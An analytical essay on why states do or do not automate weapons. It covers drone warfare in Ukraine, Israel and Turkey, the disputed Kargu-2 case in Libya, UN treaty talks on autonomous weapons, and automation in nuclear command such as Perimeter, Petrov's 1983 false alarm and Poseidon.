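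Ukrainian officials have not treated human approval as a permanent principle. In early 2023, Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step." Ukraine has endorsed a US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, but it is not binding. The reasons for loosening human control are practical, mainly jamming and the shortage of skilled pilots.

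There are also practical reasons to keep human approval of strikes. The Russian and Ukrainian armies use many of the same vehicles and often fight at close quarters, and recognition software can't reliably tell their soldiers apart. A Ukrainian drone that attacked any infantry it found could easily kill Ukrainians. Commanders' interest in protecting their own troops therefore limits autonomous strikes, much as a legal rule might elsewhere. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator but expect people to keep making strike decisions. It adds that operators still control the missions of ground robots.

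Ukraine also provides the clearest cases of uncrewed vehicles doing the work of crewed ones. Its sailors scuttled their only frigate in 2022 to stop Russia capturing it, and explosive uncrewed boats have since done much of what a surface fleet would have done in the Black Sea. On land, robots carry supplies and evacuate wounded soldiers on routes where drones would probably destroy a truck. People operate nearly all of these machines remotely. Need explains these cases well, but adoption capacity theory also fits the boats, because Ukraine had few crewed warships and so no powerful group of captains to resist the change.

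Ukraine wants to build its future air force around crewed jets, even though it has more combat experience with drones than almost any other country and strong reasons to spare its pilots. It received its first F-16s in 2024, and in late 2025 it signed letters of intent for 100 to 150 Swedish Gripen fighters and up to 100 French Rafales. The letters aren't firm orders, and Ukraine may never be able to pay for that many aircraft.

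### Israel and Turkey

In the 1990s, Israel fielded Harpy, a munition that hunts for radars without supervision. Israel, a democracy with active courts, was therefore among the first countries to use an offensive autonomous munition. It exported Harpy to China, which later built a similar weapon. Israel's continuing need to destroy air defences and its strong electronics industry explain its early adoption better than any freedom from legal limits. But Israel has not used that lead to replace its pilots. In 2024 it ordered 50 more crewed fighters, 25 F-35s and 25 new F-15s.

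Turkey adapted the assault ship *Anadolu* for drones because the United States refused to sell it the crewed F-35B fighters it had planned to put aboard. The United States had expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles. A Turkish TB3, a propeller-driven drone, took off from the ship and landed on it in November 2024. Turkey's uncrewed fighter, Kizilelma, has also shot down a target in a test.

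An alliance constraint on acquiring crewed fighters pushed Turkey towards uncrewed aircraft, whereas the constraints discussed in this debate usually limit uncrewed systems. Turkey is still pursuing crewed fighters too. It is developing a stealth fighter called Kaan and ordered 20 Eurofighter Typhoons in October 2025.

Turkey's exports could spread automation beyond the countries that develop it. The Institute for Security Studies says Turkey controls nearly two-thirds of the world market for armed drones and describes growing Turkish, Chinese and Russian military ties in Africa. Most of the aircraft sold so far are remotely operated, but a software update could later add autonomous targeting.

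### Whether a Kargu-2 chose its own targets in Libya

The most famous alleged attack by an autonomous weapon involved the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces of Libya's internationally recognised government had "hunted down" retreating fighters in 2020, using uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel also said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

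The panel didn't establish that an autonomous robot had killed anyone, though newspapers reported this as the first such killing. It described what the weapon was programmed to do, and its use of the word "or" leaves open whether remotely controlled aircraft made the attacks. It also described no specific case of a Kargu-2 killing someone in autonomous mode. STM, the manufacturer, said the drone couldn't attack until an operator pressed a button. That statement protects the company's reputation, and the operator might have pressed the button to approve a search area rather than a target.

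The Institute for Security Studies is right to say only that the test case "allegedly" took place, because nobody has published flight logs or the memory of a recovered drone, either of which might have settled the question. If the allegation is true, the first user was a government fighting for survival with weapons bought from abroad. That would fit both the need explanation and the possibility that a customer uses a weapon before its developer does. The incident still would not show that anyone had fielded an automated platform, because Kargu-2 is a munition.

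### How the powers voted and spoke at the UN

In November 2026 diplomats met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in September that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, though it was weaker than many of them wanted. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. This change is more informative than a general speech about responsibility because a fully automated platform would need to strike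 without that check.

Most delegations at the November conference wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| When | What delegates were considering |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
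| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborating" an instrument, without mentioning prohibitions or restrictions |

Under the final two-year mandate, a group of experts will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. Because the experts also need consensus, Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules.

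Russia led the opposition to a binding treaty at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы* (2026) reports that Russia argued existing humanitarian law was enough and delayed the start of the talks by demanding limits on the participation of the European Union and campaign groups. The United States also opposed a binding treaty, though diplomats told *The Guardian* that its delegates, unlike Russia's, had looked for a compromise. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, also lists Israel as an opponent.

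Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the *Guardian* story, says European and NATO states, Ukraine, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. But it also lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey, along with Japan and South Korea, as opposing a binding law and preferring a voluntary agreement. Both statements might be accurate if some of these governments preferred a voluntary agreement but would not have blocked a protocol.

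China's support for a ban may do little to limit what it fields. In 2018 it endorsed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that people couldn't stop once activated and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any military would want such a weapon. If China applied the same definition to a treaty, it could sign and still field an automated patrol aircraft that people could shut down.

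UN votes show how quickly positions on autonomous weapons change. In 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed the first resolution on them by 164 votes to 5. Russia and India voted against it, and China, Israel and Turkey abstained, according to the United Nations record. The United States voted in favour, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). In December 2024 China, India, Turkey and Ukraine abstained when the full assembly voted on another resolution.

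By November 2025, that year's UN resolution on autonomous weapons had passed by 156 votes to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. On the day of that vote, the United States joined Russia in opposing two other resolutions on military AI, including one on nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

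The American position moved closer to Russia's, although the two countries' courts and legislatures remained very different. The democracies that opposed binding rules in Geneva also tend to have strong defence industries. Diplomatic positions therefore seem more closely related to a government's interest in making these weapons than to its political system. However, votes and speeches don't show whether an air force would trust an aircraft to attack on its own.

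### Scoring the three explanations

The ratings below are rough judgements from the public record, and secret programmes could change them.

| Country | Freedom from constraints | Capacity | Need | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Low, but rising | High | Low to moderate | Uncrewed fighters on order, with people approving shots in tests |
| **China** | High | High, but untested in war | Low | Stealth drones flying beside crewed fighters |
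| **Russia** | High | Moderate | Very high | Munitions that select targets, according to Ukraine |
| **Ukraine** | Moderate | Moderate, with a great deal of combat data | Very high | Remotely operated boats and robots doing crews' work; munitions that may select targets |
| **Israel** | Moderate | High | High | Harpy, an autonomous munition, since the 1990s |
| **Turkey** | Moderate | Moderate | Low to moderate | Drones on a ship planned for crewed jets; disputed use of Kargu-2 by a customer |

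The constraint explanation fits the evidence worst. China and Russia are the least constrained, but neither is clearly ahead of the more constrained countries, and both keep buying crewed aircraft. Armed groups have even fewer constraints and haven't automated early either. Recorded drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, according to Kempkey and colleagues, who found that human skill in using drones had spread to such groups, rather than knowledge of AI.

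Constraints may still be important. If no country can yet make automated platforms work well enough, a government's freedom to use them has had little chance to affect the order. Russia and the United States worked to remove human checks from the UN text, which suggests that both expect such rules to matter later. So far, constraints have more visibly affected sales and testing. Turkey lost its F-35s, and the American collaborative combat aircraft programme requires a person to release every weapon.

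Need most clearly explains which states have moved crews out of danger and which have experimented with munitions that select targets. Ukraine and Russia did both while fighting each other. But need hasn't led either country to produce an automated fighter jet, and Ukraine has sought more crewed jets to address its weakness in the air. Need and capacity explain Israel's early use of Harpy equally well.

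A lack of capacity best explains what the major powers have not fielded. The United States and China have the strongest uncrewed jet programmes, as this explanation implies, yet both are pairing those jets with crewed fighters. Replicator's delays, the loss of the S-70 and the worries of Chinese military experts all suggest that commanders can't yet rely on uncrewed systems. Pilots' attachment to their own role may also be slowing the change. If uncrewed fighters performed as well as crewed ones in realistic trials and the American services still ordered as many crewed aircraft as before, that would be evidence of such attachment.

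## Nuclear weapons and the pressure to automate

So far, little evidence suggests that the least constrained governments automate conventional weapons first. Nuclear forces are a harder test, because the arguments for and against automation are both much stronger. One mistaken launch could kill millions of people. But a government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders and destroy its missiles may want a way to retaliate that needs no surviving leader or crew.

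The strength of that pressure depends on the country's second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government, like an automated platform that seems to be under attack, should wait if the chance of a false alarm is above *L*/(*L* + *W*), where *L* is the loss from waiting out a real attack and *W* is the harm from a mistaken war. Suppose *W* is 1,000. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea loses little by waiting, so *L* might be 1, and it should wait unless it is more than 99.9% sure that the attack is real. If a first strike would destroy the whole arsenal, leaders might put *L* at 500 and launch once they were more than two-thirds sure.

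These numbers are invented, and *L* is especially hard to set because retaliation can't bring back the dead. Retaliation is useful mainly if the enemy expects it and therefore doesn't attack.

### Horowitz's argument about second strikes

Horowitz argues that a government's confidence in its second strike largely determines whether it will use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. His reasoning runs as follows:

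1. A nuclear balance is stable if neither side feels pressure to strike first in a crisis.
2. A government that is sure it can retaliate gains little from reacting faster. Some of its weapons will survive however quickly the attack comes, so it can keep slow procedures run by people.
3. A government without that confidence fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts their communications before they can order retaliation. AI makes this fear worse if it speeds up war, even when the attacker uses only conventional weapons.
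4. Such a government has reasons to launch on warning (before any warhead lands), to give local commanders authority to launch in advance, or to hand part of the decision to software.
5. Other things being equal, the least confident states are therefore the most likely to automate in dangerous ways. He suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan.

Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to test this. He also raised a difficulty on the Texas National Security Review podcast. Russia and China have worried for decades about an American decapitation strike, so perhaps only the United States has a second strike that its leaders fully trust. If nearly every nuclear power is insecure, insecurity can't explain why some automate and others don't. Researchers would also have to measure a state's confidence in its second strike separately from its automation, for instance by reading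 what its officers write about their own forces. Otherwise they might call a state insecure just because it had automated.

AI could also make nuclear weapons easier to find, which would reduce states' confidence that the weapons would survive an attack. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow seas might detect submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once and hit them all before they moved. Small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly.

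An insecure government might still reject automation if it didn't trust the software. Horowitz describes three periods in the life of a technology. At first, people expect more than it can deliver, which leads to automation bias. This is especially dangerous in missile warning, because developers have no data on real nuclear attacks and have to train the software on simulations, although Horowitz pointed out on the podcast that human operators train on simulations too. A trust gap follows, in which people underrate the technology, as when Union generals in the American Civil War kept muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. During this period, officers in a nuclear force might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. Eventually, people learn from experience to trust the technology about as much as its performance warrants.

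Horowitz presents these periods as a conceptual model, and not every technology goes through them. He also allows that a little too much distrust could be useful in missile warning, because it makes operators check.

Horowitz also suggests that an autocrat who distrusts his soldiers may have a reason to rely on software instead, because he may fear that they would refuse to launch. But he told the podcast that leaders of all kinds want control so that they have a way out of a war, and that this has so far mattered more than the temptation to automate.

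### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to automatic retaliation with Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand". David Hoffman, who wrote a book about it, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders really began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describe roughly this sequence:

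1. After a warning of attack, the political and military leaders issue a preliminary command. It isn't a launch order. It connects the launch system, which physically can't transmit such an order in peacetime, and authorises a reserve command post to act under certain conditions.
2. The system looks for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. It checks the link to the General Staff. If the link works and there are no further signs of attack for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down.
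4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister or a junior officer.
5. If that person decides to launch, command missiles take off and transmit the order directly to the surviving missile silos.

People therefore made decisions at the beginning and near the end. The main dispute is whether the system could bypass the bunker crew. Podvig says outsiders don't know how much freedom the crew had. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a crisis after warning the enemy. According to Podvig, the idea lacked the leadership's support, and the system never operated that way.

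Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile designer, gave a similar account in a 1993 interview summarised in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. He said he and his subordinates had designed an automatic trigger that used seismic, light and radiation sensors. His institute's director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on another general's advice, and the trigger "was never realized". The summary is based on the interviewer's notes, not a recording, but it agrees with Podvig on the main point.

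The two accounts disagree about how secure Soviet leaders felt. Surikov said the people who really understood Soviet forces preferred to strike first because they did not believe they could absorb an attack and respond effectively. Podvig says the Soviet Union planned to retaliate after an attack and had considerable confidence that many of its missiles would survive. He cites a Soviet document estimating that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

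If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union rejected an automatic trigger because it didn't need one, as Horowitz's argument implies. Surikov's account would instead mean that the military rejected the trigger despite being badly frightened, probably because its commanders wanted to keep control.

An automatic trigger could in theory deter an attack by removing any doubt that a leader would retaliate. Leonid Brezhnev's behaviour in a 1972 exercise gave some reason for such doubt. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) includes a general's recollection that Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button, and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. But according to Podvig, the Soviet Union didn't try to explain even the basic principles of its nuclear command procedures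 to the United States. A secret trigger would have risked a malfunction without deterring anyone.

The United States also had rockets that could broadcast a launch order. TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* says that someone had to actively decide to use them, and that Perimeter appears to have been very similar.

### What Petrov's decision shows

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, then several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge. His crew found nothing wrong with the equipment or software, but the satellite's visual picture showed no launch. Petrov reported a false alarm. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misinterpreted a signal in difficult lighting.

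Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely and that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only a few missiles. He also knew that the warning system was new and had produced false alarms before.

NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* gives the popular view that Stanislav Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war when he reported a 1983 missile alarm as false. Pavel Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. The alarm had apparently already reached the General Staff automatically, as other alarms did with some regularity, and there is no evidence that anyone there believed it. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, so leaders would probably have issued the preliminary command at most. But Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, thought that leaders with only a couple of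 minutes to decide would have retaliated.

Even if Podvig is right, Petrov's decision shows that a person can use knowledge the designers didn't build into the software, such as how an American attack would probably begin. It doesn't show how often people catch false alarms, and it is weak evidence on whether a weapon needs a crew, because Petrov worked in a warning centre and had no missiles to launch.

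A less famous incident is better evidence for having many people in the chain of command. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed and the others recognised the order as a mistake. Thirty computers running the same software would probably all have obeyed. People can also cause false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site, without telling his superiors, ran a training programme to impress a visiting official, and the system reported a missile attack from China. Officers at a higher command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

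Petrov was also more sceptical because the machine was unreliable. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any night is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects 99% of attacks. If it also gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000, only about 1% of its alarms are real, and an officer should doubt every one. If engineers reduce false alarms to one night in a million, about 91% of alarms are real. The better system is much safer overall, but an officer would find its remaining false alarms harder to disbelieve.

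### Poseidon

Poseidon is a Russian underwater vehicle with a nuclear reactor, a nuclear warhead and no crew. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as one of several weapons that could get past American missile defences. In theory it could wait near an enemy coast for years. Horowitz calls it more a torpedo than a platform, and it is a munition because it would destroy itself in an attack.

Poseidon, Russia's nuclear underwater drone, appears to be still in development. In October 2025 Putin said that Russia had launched one from a submarine and started its reactor, which powered it "for a certain period of time", according to Navy Leaders' *Russia claims nuclear underwater drone test success*. He gave no distance, and the claim depends on his word. A few days later Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine meant to carry robotic weapons, and Janes' *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk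 made for robotic systems* (2025) still described Poseidon as "developmental". The Barents Observer reports that the *Khabarovsk* will join the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is still building a facility for Poseidon. *Russia Launches New Nuclear Submarine* (Shaikh, 2019) gave 2027 as the expected deployment date.

The obvious crewed alternative is a submarine armed with ballistic missiles:

| | Poseidon | Crewed missile submarine |
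|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | Possible in principle during the voyage, if a message gets through | Possible until the missiles leave the submarine, but not afterwards |
| **Communication** | Seawater blocks most radio signals, and nobody aboard can question a garbled order | Seawater causes the same problem, but the crew can check an order or come up to receive it again |
| **Survivability** | Needs no food or rest and avoids missile defences, but nobody can repair it at sea | Hard to find in the open ocean, and the crew can make repairs, but it has to return to port |

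Poseidon's slowness could be an advantage because it would give leaders time to change their minds. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would take two and a half days to cross 6,000 kilometres of ocean, while a ballistic missile takes about half an hour. But if an order to stop didn't get through, Poseidon could destroy a city two days after a ceasefire.

A Poseidon waiting off an enemy coast, by contrast, would need a reliable signal to attack. If Russia instead programmed it to attack when signals stopped, a broken receiver could start a nuclear war. Crewed submarines can have accidents too. Podvig records that the Soviet Union lost three nuclear-armed submarines at sea, with 25 nuclear weapons aboard.

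Poseidon has not replaced any crewed submarines so far. The two submarines known to be able to carry it, the *Belgorod* and the *Khabarovsk*, have crews, and Russia keeps building crewed ballistic-missile submarines.

### What governments have promised

In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. That year the United States, Britain and France submitted a similar commitment to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

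Russia doesn't appear to have made an equivalent public promise. On the podcast, Horowitz called it the "wild card". He said the limited information available suggests that Russia is also sceptical of letting machines decide to launch, but that Perimeter and Poseidon suggest otherwise. Russia's published doctrine has become more open to launching on warning. Podvig notes that the 2020 version allowed nuclear use after reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and that in 2024 Russia added a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons as grounds for nuclear use. Launching on warning leaves the decision with people but could give them very little time to make it.

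The promises by the other four powers would still allow a government to use software for most of the work of detecting an attack, while keeping a person in charge of the launch decision. It could also let local commanders launch without further orders, or put nuclear weapons on an uncrewed vehicle that a person sends out. Horowitz doubts that anyone could verify a stricter agreement, because governments won't let rivals inspect the software in their nuclear systems.

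The weapons governments build can be more informative. The B-21, the new American bomber, could have been uncrewed. In 2016 the general in charge of the air force's nuclear bombers and missiles said he planned for it to have a crew and that he liked "the man in the loop" very much, particularly for nuclear missions. Russian sources have speculated about building uncrewed nuclear bombers.

### Insecurity or lack of constraint

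Russia has shown the most interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, but its interest has two possible explanations. Its leaders face few legal or political constraints, and CNA's *The Shooting Party* (2025) finds that Russian strategists still fear American strikes on their command systems and nuclear forces. Both explanations also fit North Korea, and almost nothing is known about its plans.

China is a slightly more useful case. It has few constraints on its nuclear forces, yet it joined the United States in endorsing human control and has no known equivalent of Poseidon. This counts a little against the constraint explanation, though China gave up nothing by endorsing human control and nobody can verify that it is complying. China doesn't feel fully secure either, but an insecure government can build more missiles instead of automating the ones it has, and Horowitz thinks China's nuclear build-up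 is partly an attempt to make its forces more reliable.

The timing of Perimeter supports the insecurity explanation more clearly. Soviet leaders were as free of courts and voters in the 1960s as in the 1980s, so that freedom can't explain why their interest in automatic retaliation grew. Their fear of decapitation, however, had grown. Even so, insecurity has limits as an explanation, because the leadership rejected the automatic mode when that fear was high.

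Britain could one day provide a better test. It keeps all its nuclear weapons on four submarines, usually with only one on patrol. If a rival learned to track that submarine, Britain would become much less secure while its courts and Parliament stayed the same. If it then moved towards automatic retaliation, that would be strong evidence for the insecurity explanation. If it instead bought more submarines or another kind of weapon and kept people in charge of launches, insecurity alone would look like a weak reason to automate.
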